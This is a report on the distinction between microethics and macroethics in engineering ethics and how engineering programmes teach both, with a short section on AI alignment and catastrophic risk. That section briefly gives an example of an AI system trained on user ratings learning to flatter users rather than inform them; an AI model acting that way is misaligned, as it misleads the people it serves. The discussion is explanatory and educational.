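# Microethics and macroethics in engineering education, and the place of AI catastrophic risk

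## The two levels of engineering ethics and where the terms came from

Engineering ethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies how engineers ought to act and how their work affects other people. Scholars divide it into two levels. Microethics covers individual engineers' decisions and relations inside the profession, such as those with clients, colleagues or employers. Macroethics covers engineers' collective responsibility to society and society's decisions about technology.

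A defective product can raise questions at both levels. Joseph Herkert (2003), in *Professional Societies, Microethics, and Macroethics*, mentions the Turkish Airlines DC-10 disaster, a classic case in the field. The aircraft's cargo door was poorly designed, yet some people blamed the baggage handlers who had failed to secure it. The designer of such a door must decide how much carelessness to anticipate from others. Herkert approaches this question through the standard of care, the degree of caution that others may fairly demand of a person in a given position. Professionals have special knowledge and so owe more care than the people who use their products. A responsible designer therefore tries to foresee common kinds of misuse and design against them.

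Legislators and courts also have to decide who pays when the door fails. In 1996 the US Congress passed a bill that would have capped punitive damages and made it harder to hold manufacturers liable, but President Clinton vetoed it. Supporters of such reforms argued that existing law overpaid plaintiffs and discouraged new designs, including safer ones. Opponents replied that the law largely succeeded in deterring defective products and compensating the injured. Herkert judged the evidence on whether liability awards make products safer to be mixed. The US arm of IEEE, the professional society of electrical and electronics engineers, sided with the reformers in 1998. Among other things, it wanted to clear manufacturers of liability whenever the user had misused the product. Under such a rule, the baggage handler's mistake might well clear the manufacturer.

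The answer at one level can change what is possible at the other. The philosopher John Ladd and others hold that corporations are not moral agents and pursue only profit, so they do the right thing when it is profitable. If they are correct, the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few reasons a manager has to listen to a worried designer, and a law that removes the threat weakens the designer's position. Herkert suggests that engineers should examine this connection before they lobby for reform, but he has no data on how managers respond to liability risk.

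### Herkert's definitions

Later writers tend to repeat the wording of Herkert's papers from the early 2000s. *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies* (Herkert, 2004) describes microethics as "concerned with individuals and the internal relations of the engineering profession" and macroethics as concerned with "the collective, social responsibility of the engineering profession and societal decisions about technology".

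The distinction between microethics and macroethics rests on a division into three frames of reference. The individual frame covers what a single engineer does, the professional frame covers engineers as an organised body, and the social frame covers what a whole society decides. The professional frame includes both microethics, in how engineers treat their colleagues and employers, and macroethics, in what engineers as a group owe the public.

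Herkert gives some examples, from engineering and from scientific research:

| | Engineering practice | Scientific research |
|---|---|---|
| Microethics | Health and safety; bribes and gifts | Integrity; fair credit |
| Macroethics | Sustainable development; product liability | Human cloning; nanoscience |

The table seems to sort subjects by who makes the decision. Health and safety is listed under microethics, even though the safety at issue is largely the public's, because an individual engineer approves or refuses a design. Product liability is listed under macroethics because legislators and courts settle the rules, although Herkert's 2003 paper also has a section on its microethics. The entries are therefore best read as typical cases, since a subject can change rows when a different person or body has to act.

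Herkert's career offers plainer examples. In the 1970s he spent more than five years as a consulting engineer to publicly owned electric utilities. In *Trail Paving in Engineering Ethics Education*, Herkert (2025) recalls colleagues who ignored surveying errors, kept quiet about mistakes in building substations because changes would have been costly, and fudged cost estimates to win more business for their firms. He later classed all of this as microethics. He first encountered macroethics in a short course on nuclear power, where the last session dealt with "public acceptance". The speaker dismissed everyone who opposed nuclear plants as a dupe or an enemy of growth. A few years later the speaker's utility abandoned its nuclear project after spending $2.5 billion on it. Whether to build such plants at all was a question for the public, and the speaker had treated it as a defect in the public's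 understanding.

### Codes of ethics and the paramountcy clause

A code of ethics is a list of duties that a professional society publishes for its members. Engineering societies began to write these codes in the early decades of the twentieth century, according to *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, a chapter in the same 2004 volume as Herkert's workshop paper. Herkert writes that modern codes typically set out what engineers owe to the public, to employers and clients, and to one another, and often ask for competence and honesty. An explicit duty to the public was in place by 1947, when the American Engineers' Council for Professional Development adopted a code that required engineers to serve the public welfare and ensure the safety of life and health, according to *In Our Own Little World* (Lim, Hunt and colleagues, 2021).

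The paramountcy clause is the rule that public safety, health and welfare come first. According to the encyclopedia entry *Product Safety and Liability*, all current engineering codes contain a duty to protect the public, and most make that duty paramount. In the IEEE code of 1990, which Herkert quotes, members accepted responsibility for making decisions "consistent with the safety, health and welfare of the public". That sentence creates a duty but doesn't rank it above others. The ranking matters when duties conflict. If a manager orders an engineer to release a design that the engineer believes is dangerous, a paramountcy clause puts public safety above loyalty to the employer.

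However, the clause does not specify how much risk is too much, what "welfare" includes, or who will bear the consequences if an engineer refuses and loses the job. It also does not fit neatly into either level, because it protects the public at large by binding the individual members who sign up to the code.

### From Ladd to Herkert

The terms entered engineering ethics as part of an attack on these codes. In the subtitle of his 1980 essay "The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics", Ladd called that quest an intellectual and moral confusion. According to Herkert's summary, Ladd thought that professions write codes mainly to look good in public, that the codes serve the professions' own interests, and that they contribute little to ethical reasoning. He also charged them with ethical conventionalism, the view that something is right because a group has agreed on it. This charge rests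 on the idea that acting ethically means freely judging for oneself what is right, in which case obeying a committee's rule is not acting ethically, even if the rule is good.

Ladd also argued that codes divert engineers from macroethical problems. He used "microethics" to mean the relations between individual professionals and their clients, colleagues and employers, and "macroethics" to mean the problems that members of a profession face as a group in their relation to society. The term "macroethics" therefore referred from the start to problems that Ladd believed the profession was overlooking.

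Codes have had defenders, most notably the philosopher Michael Davis, who regards them as the ethical standards of the engineering profession. Davis argues that engineers have practical reasons to support their code, since it helps create workplaces where people can behave ethically and helps make engineering a profession its members need not be ashamed of. Ladd's central objection does not really answer this argument, because a shared rule may be very useful to an engineer under pressure from a manager even if ethics is more than following rules. Ladd's complaint about attention is harder to answer on Davis's grounds, since a code could support individuals at work and still leave the profession's larger choices unexamined.

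Another philosopher, Richard De George, similarly separated "ethics in engineering", which concerns the actions of individual engineers, from "ethics of engineering", which covers the role of engineers in industry and other organisations, the professional societies, and the responsibilities of the profession. Ladd treats an engineer's dispute with an employer as microethics, whereas De George would group the relations between engineers and their organisations with the profession's duties to society. The date of De George's distinction is not quite certain. Lim and colleagues give 1981, while Herkert took it second-hand from a 1993 article on structural failures by W. M. K. Roddis.

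In 1990 the political philosopher Langdon Winner applied the complaint to teaching. His essay "Engineering Ethics and Political Imagination" criticised courses built on case studies of individual dilemmas, in which students have to say what an engineer should do at a moment of crisis. Winner granted that honest lives and wise choices matter, but he thought engineers also have an obligation to join with others in "the difficult work of defining what the crucial choices are". Students don't practise that work if they are given only dilemmas that somebody else has framed.

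*Powerline*, a book Herkert once used in his teaching, contains a good example of what Winner had in mind, although Winner does not give it himself. It tells of farmers who fought a high-voltage line across their prime farmland. Engineers had chosen the route by a numerical method that gave each kind of land an "avoidance" value, and the value for farmland was zero. Every engineer on such a project could do the calculation honestly and competently and take no bribes, but the decision that mattered to the farmers was to value farmland at zero. A case study that began with the finished route would never examine that decision.

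Two engineers added vocabularies of their own in the 1990s. G. F. McLean, in 1993, distinguished technical ethics (the technical decisions engineers make), professional ethics (their dealings with managers, employers and one another) and social ethics (society's policy decisions about technology). W. H. Vanderburg, in 1995, wrote of a microlevel analysis of "individual technologies or practitioners" and a macrolevel analysis of "technology as a whole". The profession itself, which had been Ladd's whole subject, has no place in Vanderburg's scheme. Herkert set the four accounts side by side, roughly as follows:

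| | The individual engineer (micro) | Relations inside the profession (micro) | The profession's duties to society (macro) | Society's decisions (macro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladd | | Microethics | Macroethics | |
| De George | Ethics in engineering | Ethics of engineering | Ethics of engineering | |
| McLean | Technical ethics | Professional ethics | | Social ethics |
| Vanderburg | Microlevel analysis | | | Macrolevel analysis |

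None of the four fills every column. Herkert joined them. He had met the words "microethics" and "macroethics" in Ladd's essay, which he read in an anthology edited by Deborah Johnson, and Winner's essay in the same book impressed him as much. Starting with his first journal article on the two levels in 2001, he widened microethics to include the individual engineer's technical decisions as well as relations inside the profession, and macroethics to include society's decisions about technology as well as the profession's collective duties. Davis and other scholars have since disputed where the line between the two should fall.

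Herkert's wider definition included people whom Ladd's had left out. Ladd's macroethics concerns what engineers as a group should do, while half of Herkert's concerns choices in which engineers have one voice among many, or none. This makes room for the nuclear plant and the liability statute, but it also makes it less clear who is supposed to act. A student can more easily see what follows from "engineers should do this" than from "society should decide this". Herkert's response was to look to the professional societies, which can back an individual member in a dispute and speak for the profession on public policy. He acknowledged that their record on both counts was uneven.

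In all these papers, Herkert also argued that most research and teaching in engineering ethics had stayed at the micro level. In the 2003 paper he based this on Winner's criticism and his own knowledge of the field, not on a count of courses. Herkert (2005), in *Ways of thinking about and teaching ethical problem solving*, repeated the claim and extended it to online teaching materials. He recommended that courses cover both levels and use cases that place a decision in its individual, professional and societal contexts together. He also wanted engineering ethics to have closer ties with the social study of science and technology and with computer ethics, which had developed separately.

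### Alignment, AI safety and catastrophic risk

Teaching about artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the question of levels again. In this field, alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and also the research on that problem. The problem arises because developers largely train these systems rather than write out their behaviour line by line. A system trained to earn good ratings from users, for instance, may learn to flatter them when the developers wanted it to inform them. AI safety is the broader study of preventing harm from AI systems, and much of it centres on catastrophic harm.

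A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. An existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future potential. If a disaster killed many millions of people and humanity later recovered, it would be catastrophic but not existential.

Teaching about catastrophic AI risk is not necessarily macroethics, because Herkert's definitions do not depend on the size of the harm. An AI researcher deciding whether to report a failed safety test faces a microethical question, even if the failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Macroethical questions include whether companies should be free to build a system that nobody knows how to align, and who should have a say in that. A lecture on training methods might prepare students for either kind of question, but it might also raise no ethical question at all.

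## Competing ways to draw the line

A typical microethical case involves one engineer who has to decide on one act and can fix the problem alone. Macroethical cases typically involve technologies that many people have shaped, and any remedy has to come through law or policy. Herkert's definitions cover both, but a case can have some of these features without the others, and "macroethics" has come to mean several things. *A Multi-level Review of Engineering Ethics Education* lists three kinds of macroethical aim in teaching: changing the context of engineering work so that engineers can act ethically, developing technologies that suit democratic institutions, and taking part in public policy. A teacher could pursue any one of these without the other two.

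### Professional norms and the ends of the work

McAninch, a philosopher, separates the norms internal to the engineer's role from the ends that the engineer's work serves. The norms of the role forbid bribery and fraud, for example, and require engineers to keep clients' secrets. Whether to build a particular weapon at all is a question about ends. *Empathy's Role in Engineering Ethics* quotes McAninch as writing that actions can comply fully with microethical standards "and yet still generate macro-ethical concerns".

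On this reading, the number of people deciding doesn't matter. A single engineer deciding whether to take a job at a weapons company faces a macroethical question. In Herkert's terms, the same choice looks microethical because an individual makes it.

The boundary can also move when a profession writes a view about ends into its rules. The American Institute of Architects did this in 2020 by barring its members from designing execution chambers. The paramountcy clause has a similar effect on a much larger scale. *Empathy's Role in Engineering Ethics* points out that engineers bound by the clause can't follow the norms of their role without considering what their products do to the public.

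### Davis's middle level

Michael Davis, who defended codes of ethics against Ladd, thinks the micro and macro levels leave out the place where engineers work. In "Engineers and Sustainability" (Journal of Applied Ethics and Philosophy, 2010), he notes that Ladd took the distinction from economics, where "micro" refers to markets and "macro" to the economy of a whole state. Philosophers in 1980 wrote mostly about individuals or governments. Davis adds a middle level, "meso-ethics", for civil society, meaning the businesses, professions, charities and clubs that people are free to form under the law.

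Meso-ethics consists of special standards that bind only the members of such a group. A person who joins a club implicitly promises to follow its rules. Ordinary morality requires people to keep their promises, so the rules bind that member morally, provided they are morally permissible. Similarly, someone who gets a job by claiming to be a mechanical engineer leads the employer to expect work that meets the profession's code. The engineer also benefits from the profession's good name, and it would be unfair to take that benefit while ignoring the standards behind it.

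One of Davis's examples is an office printer that a company expects to sell about 10,000 of. An engineer on the project wonders whether to recommend two-sided printing as the default instead of the customary one-sided printing. The change would cost almost nothing, and because several people share most office printers, it could affect several times 10,000 users. Davis classes the decision as meso-ethical because the engineer can make the change only by working within a company, and the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers tells members to consider the environmental impact of their work. The change needs no new law or government policy. Davis uses "macro" to describe the agent, a political society, rather than the number of people affected. He argues that if scale were enough, many routine engineering decisions would already count as macroethical, and much of the complaint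 that courses neglect macroethics would be false.

A harder example is a kitchen wastebasket with a battery-powered lid, which the design team thinks is bad for the environment. If the sales department insists on it, the engineers can appeal to senior managers, ask a professional society to adopt a standard against such designs, or lobby Congress for a regulation. Davis holds that their problem would remain meso-ethical because they would be acting as engineers at every step, while the members of Congress voting on the regulation would face a macroethical problem.

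Davis and Herkert argued about this by email in 2009. Davis compared splitting the profession between two levels to Solomon's threat to cut a baby in half. Herkert replied that a profession's internal and external relations are very different, and that this difference had drawn him to the distinction. In practice, their positions were similar. Davis gives his students a seven-step procedure for making decisions. In the last step, they consider how to make facing such a decision again less likely, for instance by changing their organisation's policy or working for a new statute. Herkert called this close to his own position, although he thought engineers could get involved without first having a dispute over a design.

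The theoretical difference still affects what belongs in a course. Davis would say that questions about what society as a whole should do belong to political philosophy or technology assessment, because engineers do not decide them as engineers. On that view, a class could discuss what engineers should do about a proposed nuclear plant, but not whether the country should build it.

Davis's scheme also requires members of a profession to know what standards they have accepted. He believes his argument would apply to computer scientists with small changes, but Zuber, Kacianka and Gogoll (2022), in *Big data ethics, machine ethics or information ethics?*, give some reason to doubt this. They observe that software developers have no single shared value comparable to healing in medicine, and no licensing system like those for doctors and lawyers. People who call themselves software developers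 may therefore have promised their employers and the public much less than mechanical engineers have.

### Structure and agency

Conlon (2011), in *Marco, Micro, Structure, Agency* (the first word is a misprint for "Macro"), approaches the problem through sociology. He borrows a grid from the American sociologist George Ritzer, who classified social phenomena in two ways. One is size, from whole societies down to individual action. The other is whether something has a material existence, like a bureaucracy, or exists only as an idea, like a norm. Ritzer calls the former objective and the latter subjective. Conlon uses the grid to sort approaches to engineering ethics by what they focus on:

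| | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Social, economic and political structures; public policy | The goals and values of the profession |
| Micro | Organisational culture and processes | The individual engineer's awareness and willpower |

Most case-study teaching deals with individual awareness, since students read about an engineer in a dilemma and work out what that person should do. A class on organisational culture might study how people at NASA and its contractors came to accept a known flaw in the Challenger space shuttle. In a class on the profession's values, students would discuss what engineering is for. Richard De George's work on the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for fuel-tank fires, takes the policy approach. He asked what changes in organisations and the law would prevent companies from pressuring their engineers as Ford had.

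Conlon then recommends that teachers stop sorting issues neatly into micro and macro. He would rather ask about agency (what people are able to do) and structure (the laws, markets and organisations that help or hinder them). His counterexample is safe design, which Herkert placed under microethics. A product's safety depends on the engineer's attitude, but also on the company's culture, the pressure to release the product, and public policy, including the liability rules that Herkert counted as macroethics.

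Structures can also enable engineers to do more. Conlon's example is building regulations. Engineers who want to make a building accessible to disabled people, or to save energy, may fail to persuade a client to pay for it. If the regulations require these features, the client has to accept them. This gives the engineers more agency, although they lose some autonomy because the state now dictates part of the design.

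Davis distrusts sociological explanations because they can make a decision look like the inevitable result of social forces. Conlon concedes that some sociologists have treated people as dopes who merely act out their culture but, following the sociologist Margaret Archer, he replies that social structures have effects only through what people do. That seems right, and it means engineers still have choices to make when the problem lies in a law or a market. This account of agency does not settle which structures should change. Conlon wants teachers to show students that there are alternatives to market-based systems, but a reader could accept his whole account of agency and still reject that political position.

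### Moral and political questions

Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, discuss embedded ethics, which instructors teach in short modules inside technical courses. They think these modules often confuse individual conduct with matters for society, and they propose that instructors plan each module in three dimensions: ethical, moral and political. They use "ethical" in an unusual sense, from the Greek *ethos*, to refer to the goal of making certain ways of seeing a technical system habitual, much as practice makes good coding habitual. The moral dimension covers right and wrong in individual conduct, and the political dimension covers institutions and authority. Only these last two correspond, roughly, to microethics and macroethics.

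Their running example is a hypothetical module on self-driving cars. Suppose a car's software is worse at recognising pedestrians with darker skin. The engineers can use their limited training resources to correct this, or to reduce accidents overall and leave the disparity in place. Whether one choice is fairer than the other is a moral question. The political questions include who has the authority to choose and whether passengers or pedestrians should have a say.

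Ferdman and Ratti describe two ways to understand the political dimension. On the "domain view", moral and political philosophers ask the same questions, the former about individual conduct and the latter about institutions. On the "core-value view", politics has its own question of what people ought to do when they disagree about what they ought to do. Whether an issue is political on this second view does not depend on how many people act. An engineer working alone on a rule that distributes risk across a city raises a political question, because the residents have to live with a decision they never authorised anyone to make.

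The domain view includes structural injustice, in which laws, norms and background conditions hold some people back even though no individual is to blame. For example, if thousands of cars follow the same driving rule, the combined effects could harm a group already facing discrimination, even if each engineer and owner acted reasonably.

### Microethics as the study of small acts

Writers on medicine and data science use "microethics" in a different sense. Gorichanaz (2025), in *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace*, describes it as seeing the ethical relevance of even small acts. Examples would be a doctor's choice of words when giving a diagnosis or a data scientist's decision to drop incomplete records. Gorichanaz, who studies people who design digital products, writes that discussions of ethics in that field have focused too much on macroethics, by which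 he means broad principles that are hard to apply at work. This is compatible with Herkert's opposite complaint about engineering ethics, because Herkert objected to a narrow focus on individuals and Gorichanaz to a lack of practical detail.

Whether a situation is ordinary is a separate question from whether it is individual. A committee's routine revision of a technical standard, for example, is both ordinary and collective. *Engineering Students as Co-creators in an Ethics of Technology Course* therefore classifies teaching cases both by scope (micro or macro) and by how often the situation arises, from rare disasters to common events in a career.

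Zuber and colleagues use "micro", "meso" and "macro" in yet another sense, to describe the breadth of a field of study. They class the ethics of AI as micro because it deals with one kind of technology.

### Four questions

These authors disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The table below organizes their disputes by four recurring questions. This scheme is the report's own synthesis, and none of the authors proposes it.

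| Question | Micro answer | Macro answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | One engineer or a small team | A profession, a government or a whole society |
| Who is answerable? | The person who made the decision | Many people jointly, or an institution |
| What is judged? | A single act | A technology and the ends it serves |
| Where does the remedy lie? | In the engineer's own work | In law, public policy or professional standards |

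Some answers fall in between. Davis would put a company or a professional society in the middle of the first row. In the third row, practices, such as a company's usual way of testing its products, fall between a single act and a whole technology.

### A road-navigation app

*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) presents a teaching case about apps such as Waze, which use live traffic data to find a driver the fastest route. Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic method for finding routes, gives each stretch of road a weight and looks for the route with the lowest total. It relies on the first part of a shortest route being a shortest route itself, which can be false when the weights are travel times that change with the traffic. In one of the paper's examples, a driver who takes the quickest way to a junction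 reaches the destination at time 11 because the next road is slow then, while a driver who takes longer to reach the junction arrives at time 3.

Such conditions are unusual, but a programmer who carelessly ignored them would have made a professional mistake. In that case, all four questions have a micro answer. The programmer acted and is answerable, the fault is a single piece of bad work, and the programmer can correct it.

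The answers differ if the software works perfectly. Suppose it sends a driver down a quiet residential street to save two minutes. One extra car does little harm, but if thousands of drivers get the same advice, residents get heavy traffic outside their homes. Bellenguez and colleagues describe a conflict between the app's users and other groups such as residents, parents and truck drivers. Local authorities also lose some of their ability to coordinate traffic.

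A small team at the company wrote the rule that ranks routes by the driver's travel time. No government took part, so the case is micro, or at Davis's middle level, when classified by who acts.

It is less clear who is responsible. Each driver added only one car, and the team chose its rule before any of the journeys took place. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that designers bear some of the responsibility but cannot bear all of it, and that some of it is collective and political. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an outcome because many people each contributed a little to it. On the question of responsibility, the case is closer to macroethics.

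There is almost nothing wrong with a single route recommendation judged on its own. The problem comes from choosing the best route for each driver separately, without accounting for the people who live along the way. A critic could also judge the technology and its purpose, and ask whether a private company should be redirecting a town's traffic at all.

The remedy could be a microethical decision by the team or a macroethical one by government. The team could make residential streets count as slower than they are, which might take only a small software change. But drivers might then switch to a rival app, and the street would be no quieter. The council could close the street to through traffic, or a legislature could require every navigation app to avoid certain streets. A rule for every app would work like Conlon's building regulations, because the team could protect residents without losing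 users to a competitor. A teacher who treated the case only as microethics or only as macroethics might overlook either that law or the change the team could make by itself.

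## How engineering programmes teach each level and what students learn

Few engineering students would come across a case like the navigation app if their degree did not include ethics. In the United States, much of the pressure to include it comes from ABET, which accredits degree programmes in engineering and computing. To be accredited, a programme must show outside reviewers that it meets ABET's published criteria.

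### What accreditors ask for

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), which applies to reviews in 2026–27, requires engineering programmes to teach seven abilities, called student outcomes. Two of them bear directly on ethics. Outcome 4 is "an ability to recognize ethical and professional responsibilities in engineering situations" and to make informed judgements that consider the global, economic, environmental and societal impact of engineering solutions. Outcome 2 is the ability to design solutions that meet a specified need while considering public health, safety and welfare, as well as cultural, social and other factors.

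Both outcomes have some macroethical content, because students have to think about effects on society, but both describe an individual engineer who already has a problem to solve. A programme could meet them without addressing whether anyone should build the product, or what engineers as a group could do about a bad law. ABET requires at least 30 semester credit hours of mathematics and basic science and 45 of engineering topics, but it sets no minimum for ethics. Neither AI nor catastrophic risk appears in the outcomes or the general curriculum requirements.

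ABET has separate rules for computing degrees. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* require graduates to be able to recognise professional responsibilities and make informed judgements "based on legal and ethical principles", which is close to microethics. Programmes must also cover the local and global impacts of computing on individuals, organisations and society. A teacher could include catastrophic AI risk among these impacts, but the general criteria don't require it.

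In October 2025 ABET published draft criteria for degree programmes with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or similar terms in their titles. Students would take at least 42 credit hours of AI coursework. "Ethics and responsible AI" is one of seven fundamental topics, with others including machine learning and system architecture. The draft does not define the phrase, so a programme could meet the requirement with lectures on biased training data, on alignment, or on both. CSAB (2026), the lead society for these criteria, reports that ABET's computing commission approved them in July 2026. If they pass a final vote on 6 November, they will take effect in autumn 2027.

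At the same meetings, the commission proposed that all accredited computing programmes cover the responsible use of AI, and drafted a new definition of "professional responsibilities". CSAB expects a final decision on both in autumn 2027. The phrase "responsible use" suggests that the first proposal is more about how people apply AI tools than whether companies should build them, although the wording could still change.

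### The CS2023 guidelines

Professional societies also publish curriculum guidelines, which advise departments on what to teach in more detail than accreditation criteria do. The current guidelines for computer science are *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), which Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024) wrote for ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

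CS2023 divides computer science into seventeen areas. One of them, "Society, Ethics, and the Profession", has eleven units. The unit on professional ethics is mostly microethics, while those on social context, sustainability and the economies of computing are mostly macroethics. Others cover topics such as privacy, intellectual property and computing history. Most of the technical areas also contain a unit on society and ethics, so a student may encounter the subject in a course on databases or operating systems. The unit in the AI area is called "Applications and Societal Impact".

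None of the eleven unit titles refers to catastrophic or long-term AI risk. ACM's *SEP CS Core*, which appears to be a draft list of what every computer science graduate should know about society and ethics, has no topic on it either. The nearest entry is on the social implications of computing at a time when AI capabilities are "rapidly evolving". More specific entries concern facial recognition, policing software and the influence of AI on political ideology. For microethics, students should learn how to recognise and report designs or conduct that may violate the law or a code of ethics. The list has no core topics on the economics of computing, where a class might study how competition affects what companies build. A department could easily teach catastrophic risk under these headings, but would have to do so on its own initiative.

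### How the case method works

Case studies are among the most popular ways to teach engineering ethics. Instructors vary the details, but a typical exercise starts with a short story. Suppose that a company makes gas heaters for homes. An engineer there finds that a safety valve stuck in 3 of 200 tests. Her manager tells her to approve the valve anyway, because a shipment is due on Friday. Students might then work through the case like this:

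1. They state the problem as the engineer faces it, which is whether to approve the valve.
2. They separate what she knows from what she doesn't. She knows how often the valve stuck, but perhaps not whether a stuck valve would leak gas.
3. They list the people her decision affects, including customers, the manager and the engineer herself, and what each of them could lose.
4. They consult a code of ethics. The paramountcy clause favours the customers, while other clauses tell her to serve her employer faithfully and keep its business confidential.
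5. They list her options. She could approve the valve, ask for more tests, refuse to sign, appeal to a senior manager or report the company to a regulator.
6. They choose an option and defend it in discussion or in an essay.

This is useful practice because young engineers face this kind of pressure, and students who have done the exercise know they have options besides obeying or resigning.

The method tends towards individual dilemmas because the story has a main character. Students ask what she should do, look up her duties in the code, and consider only what one person could do within a few days. They take for granted that the company may approve its own valves and that a manager can overrule a failed test. A teacher could ask why no independent laboratory tests the valves, but would need to know something about regulation and the heating industry, and the answers would be harder to grade.

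Using a real disaster does not necessarily solve this. In *A Multi-level Review of Engineering Ethics Education*, Diana Martin, Eddie Conlon and Brian Bowe cite Pearce and Tombs, who argue that accident analysts tend to concentrate on immediate causes, such as production pressure, poor communication or a lack of training, and pay less attention to the economic and political conditions behind them. Students in a class on a real gas explosion could likewise discuss the manager's deadline without asking why the company was in such a hurry.

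Examinations may reinforce the habit. Many US programmes assess what students know about ethics with the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, part of the route to a professional licence. A research team led by Angela Bielefeldt, an engineering professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, was concerned that using the exam this way implies a focus on microethics. The team also noted that programmes' self-assessments for ABET do not distinguish between microethics and macroethics.

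Researchers know little about how well the case method works. Few studies have tested which kinds of case serve which goals, or examined how instructors present them. Martin, Conlon and Bowe quote the philosopher Abaté, who writes of the method's "alleged superiority".

### What instructors teach

*Efficacy of Macroethics Education in Engineering* (Bielefeldt, 2019) describes a five-year project on how US faculty teach macroethics to engineering and computing students. Bielefeldt's team conducted a large national survey of faculty, then interviewed some who were teaching macroethics effectively and wrote up 35 examples of their teaching. The team assessed the results of 11 examples in more detail, using student surveys, graded student work and, in some cases, focus groups or surveys of alumni. The macroethical issues the project names include sustainability, poverty, peace and security, social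 justice and nanoscience. AI is not among them, perhaps because the project started in 2015.

The team deliberately chose effective teachers, so the 35 examples are good evidence of what a committed teacher can do but little evidence of usual practice. The surveys are more informative about that. Instructors the team surveyed used an average of two assessment methods per course, commonly reflective essays and individual assignments. None used a standardised test of ethical reasoning, and they did not know that such tests existed. Without a common measure, it is hard to compare what students learn in different courses.

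Martin, Conlon and Bowe searched for research on undergraduate engineering ethics published between 2000 and 2020, and added papers from the field's main journals and conferences. Their review, *A Multi-level Review of Engineering Ethics Education*, concludes that the microethical approach prevails. Teaching concentrates on professional codes, safety and plagiarism, and gives less attention to equity, the history of ideas about engineering, and the profession's broader mission. This is stronger evidence for Herkert's complaint than he had himself. But the review covers only published research, mostly in English and from a few rich countries, and courses that nobody has written about may differ.

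Part of the explanation is the instructors' own training. Most studied engineering and may never have taken an ethics course, and some regard ethics as a private matter for students' families. Those who do teach it often report feeling isolated. Engineers can teach a course jointly with philosophers or social scientists, but this takes time and money and counts little towards promotion. A code of ethics and a short case are much easier to add to a technical course than a discussion of energy policy.

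Instructors and students can also see the same teaching differently. In a study by Holsapple and colleagues, faculty believed that they went beyond codes and dealt with complex issues with nuance, but students reported hearing simple messages about right and wrong.

Accreditation has helped increase the amount of ethics teaching. A survey of US course catalogues in 1998 found that fewer than 27% of colleges had a compulsory course that addressed ethics. ABET then began requiring programmes to show that graduates had "an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility", and later studies found more compulsory courses. Instructors in Ireland reported a similar rise, from "virtually nothing", after their accreditor introduced an ethics requirement.

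The effect on quality is less clear. When Irish programmes assessed themselves for accreditation, ethics had the lowest weight of all the required outcomes. In the United States, Colby and Sullivan examined 100 programmes at 40 engineering schools and found that few had a systematic approach to professional responsibility in a broad sense. Accreditors may be partly responsible, since Barry and Ohland found that programmes got little useful feedback on ethics from their reviewers, which left most of them unsure how much to teach. A department in that position can reasonably add one lecture just to meet the requirement.

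### What students take from it

Much of the research on students takes place in ethics courses, where students can guess what the teacher wants to hear. Lim and colleagues instead spent three years studying a technical class for third-year undergraduates. The course covered military technologies, which raise ethical questions, but students still had difficulty seeing the social and ethical side of engineering as relevant. When asked about it, many pointed to an invention's immediate usefulness or greater efficiency.

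Those answers have some basis, since a more efficient machine can benefit society. But they treat efficiency as the only ethical question, and a weapon can easily be efficient and still be unethical. Lim and colleagues attribute much of this to tightly planned degree programmes, which leave students little time to explore ethical questions or to meet students from other departments, who might see things differently. The study covers one class in depth, so it can't show how common these attitudes are.

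Schiff and colleagues found a somewhat different gap. Their students cared about macroethical problems but could not connect them to their own field. A student might worry about climate change, for example, without seeing what a course on circuit design has to do with it. Since this student already thinks the problem matters, a lecture on its seriousness would probably add less than an example of how circuit designers affect energy use.

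In a study published in 2014, the sociologist Erin Cech surveyed engineering students at several institutions as they moved through their degrees. Their concern for public welfare fell between the first year and the last, and it did not recover after they started work. The decline was associated with programmes that emphasised technical skills at the expense of ethics and social engagement.

Cech attributes this to a "culture of disengagement" supported by three beliefs. The first is that anything non-technical, including politics, is irrelevant to engineering, the second is that social skills are worth less than technical ones, and the third is that society already rewards people fairly, which makes its present structure seem natural and legitimate. A student who accepts all three could still report test results honestly, but macroethical questions would seem to them either someone else's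 job or already settled.

Engineering courses may not have caused the fall in concern, since people's priorities may change at that age whatever they study. The link between the fall and the emphasis of particular programmes makes this explanation less likely. But students choose their programmes, and those who choose a narrowly technical one may already have been more likely to lose interest. Other studies have had broadly similar results to Cech's. Bielefeldt and Canney found that most engineering students' attitudes to social responsibility stayed flat or declined. Garibay found that students came to attach less importance to working for social change. Tormey and colleagues found that moral reasoning declined even among students who had received ethics training, and they attributed this to the culture of the programme as a whole.

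Results from courses devoted to ethics are more encouraging. Hashemian and Loui gave engineering students a case and compared those who had taken an ethics course with those who had not. Students without the course tended to regard the problem as "not my business", while those who had taken it showed a stronger sense of responsibility and were more willing to act. But the course was an elective, and students who choose to study ethics probably care more about it to begin with.

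In another study, Loui followed students through a course based on real incidents and open discussion. The students grew more confident in their moral reasoning, and a minority came to think of responsibility as looking after society, rather than mainly as a matter of who was to blame. It seems that cases can lead some students from microethics to macroethics, but that most need more direct help.

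### Ethics training and conduct at work

Classroom studies don't show whether ethics teaching affects how engineers later act at work. Cech, Cynthia Finelli and Elana Goldenkoff surveyed more than 500 working engineers and found that those with ethics training were more likely to notice ethical problems and to act on them.

This is encouraging, but a survey of this kind shows only that training and action are correlated. Conscientious engineers may seek out training and might have spoken up without it. Companies that pay for training may also have safer ways to report a problem, which could explain the difference. Some engineers may have sought training because they had already run into trouble. "Noticing" is also hard to interpret, because an engineer who has taken a course may call something an ethical problem when an untrained colleague would see the same thing as a disagreement with the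 boss.

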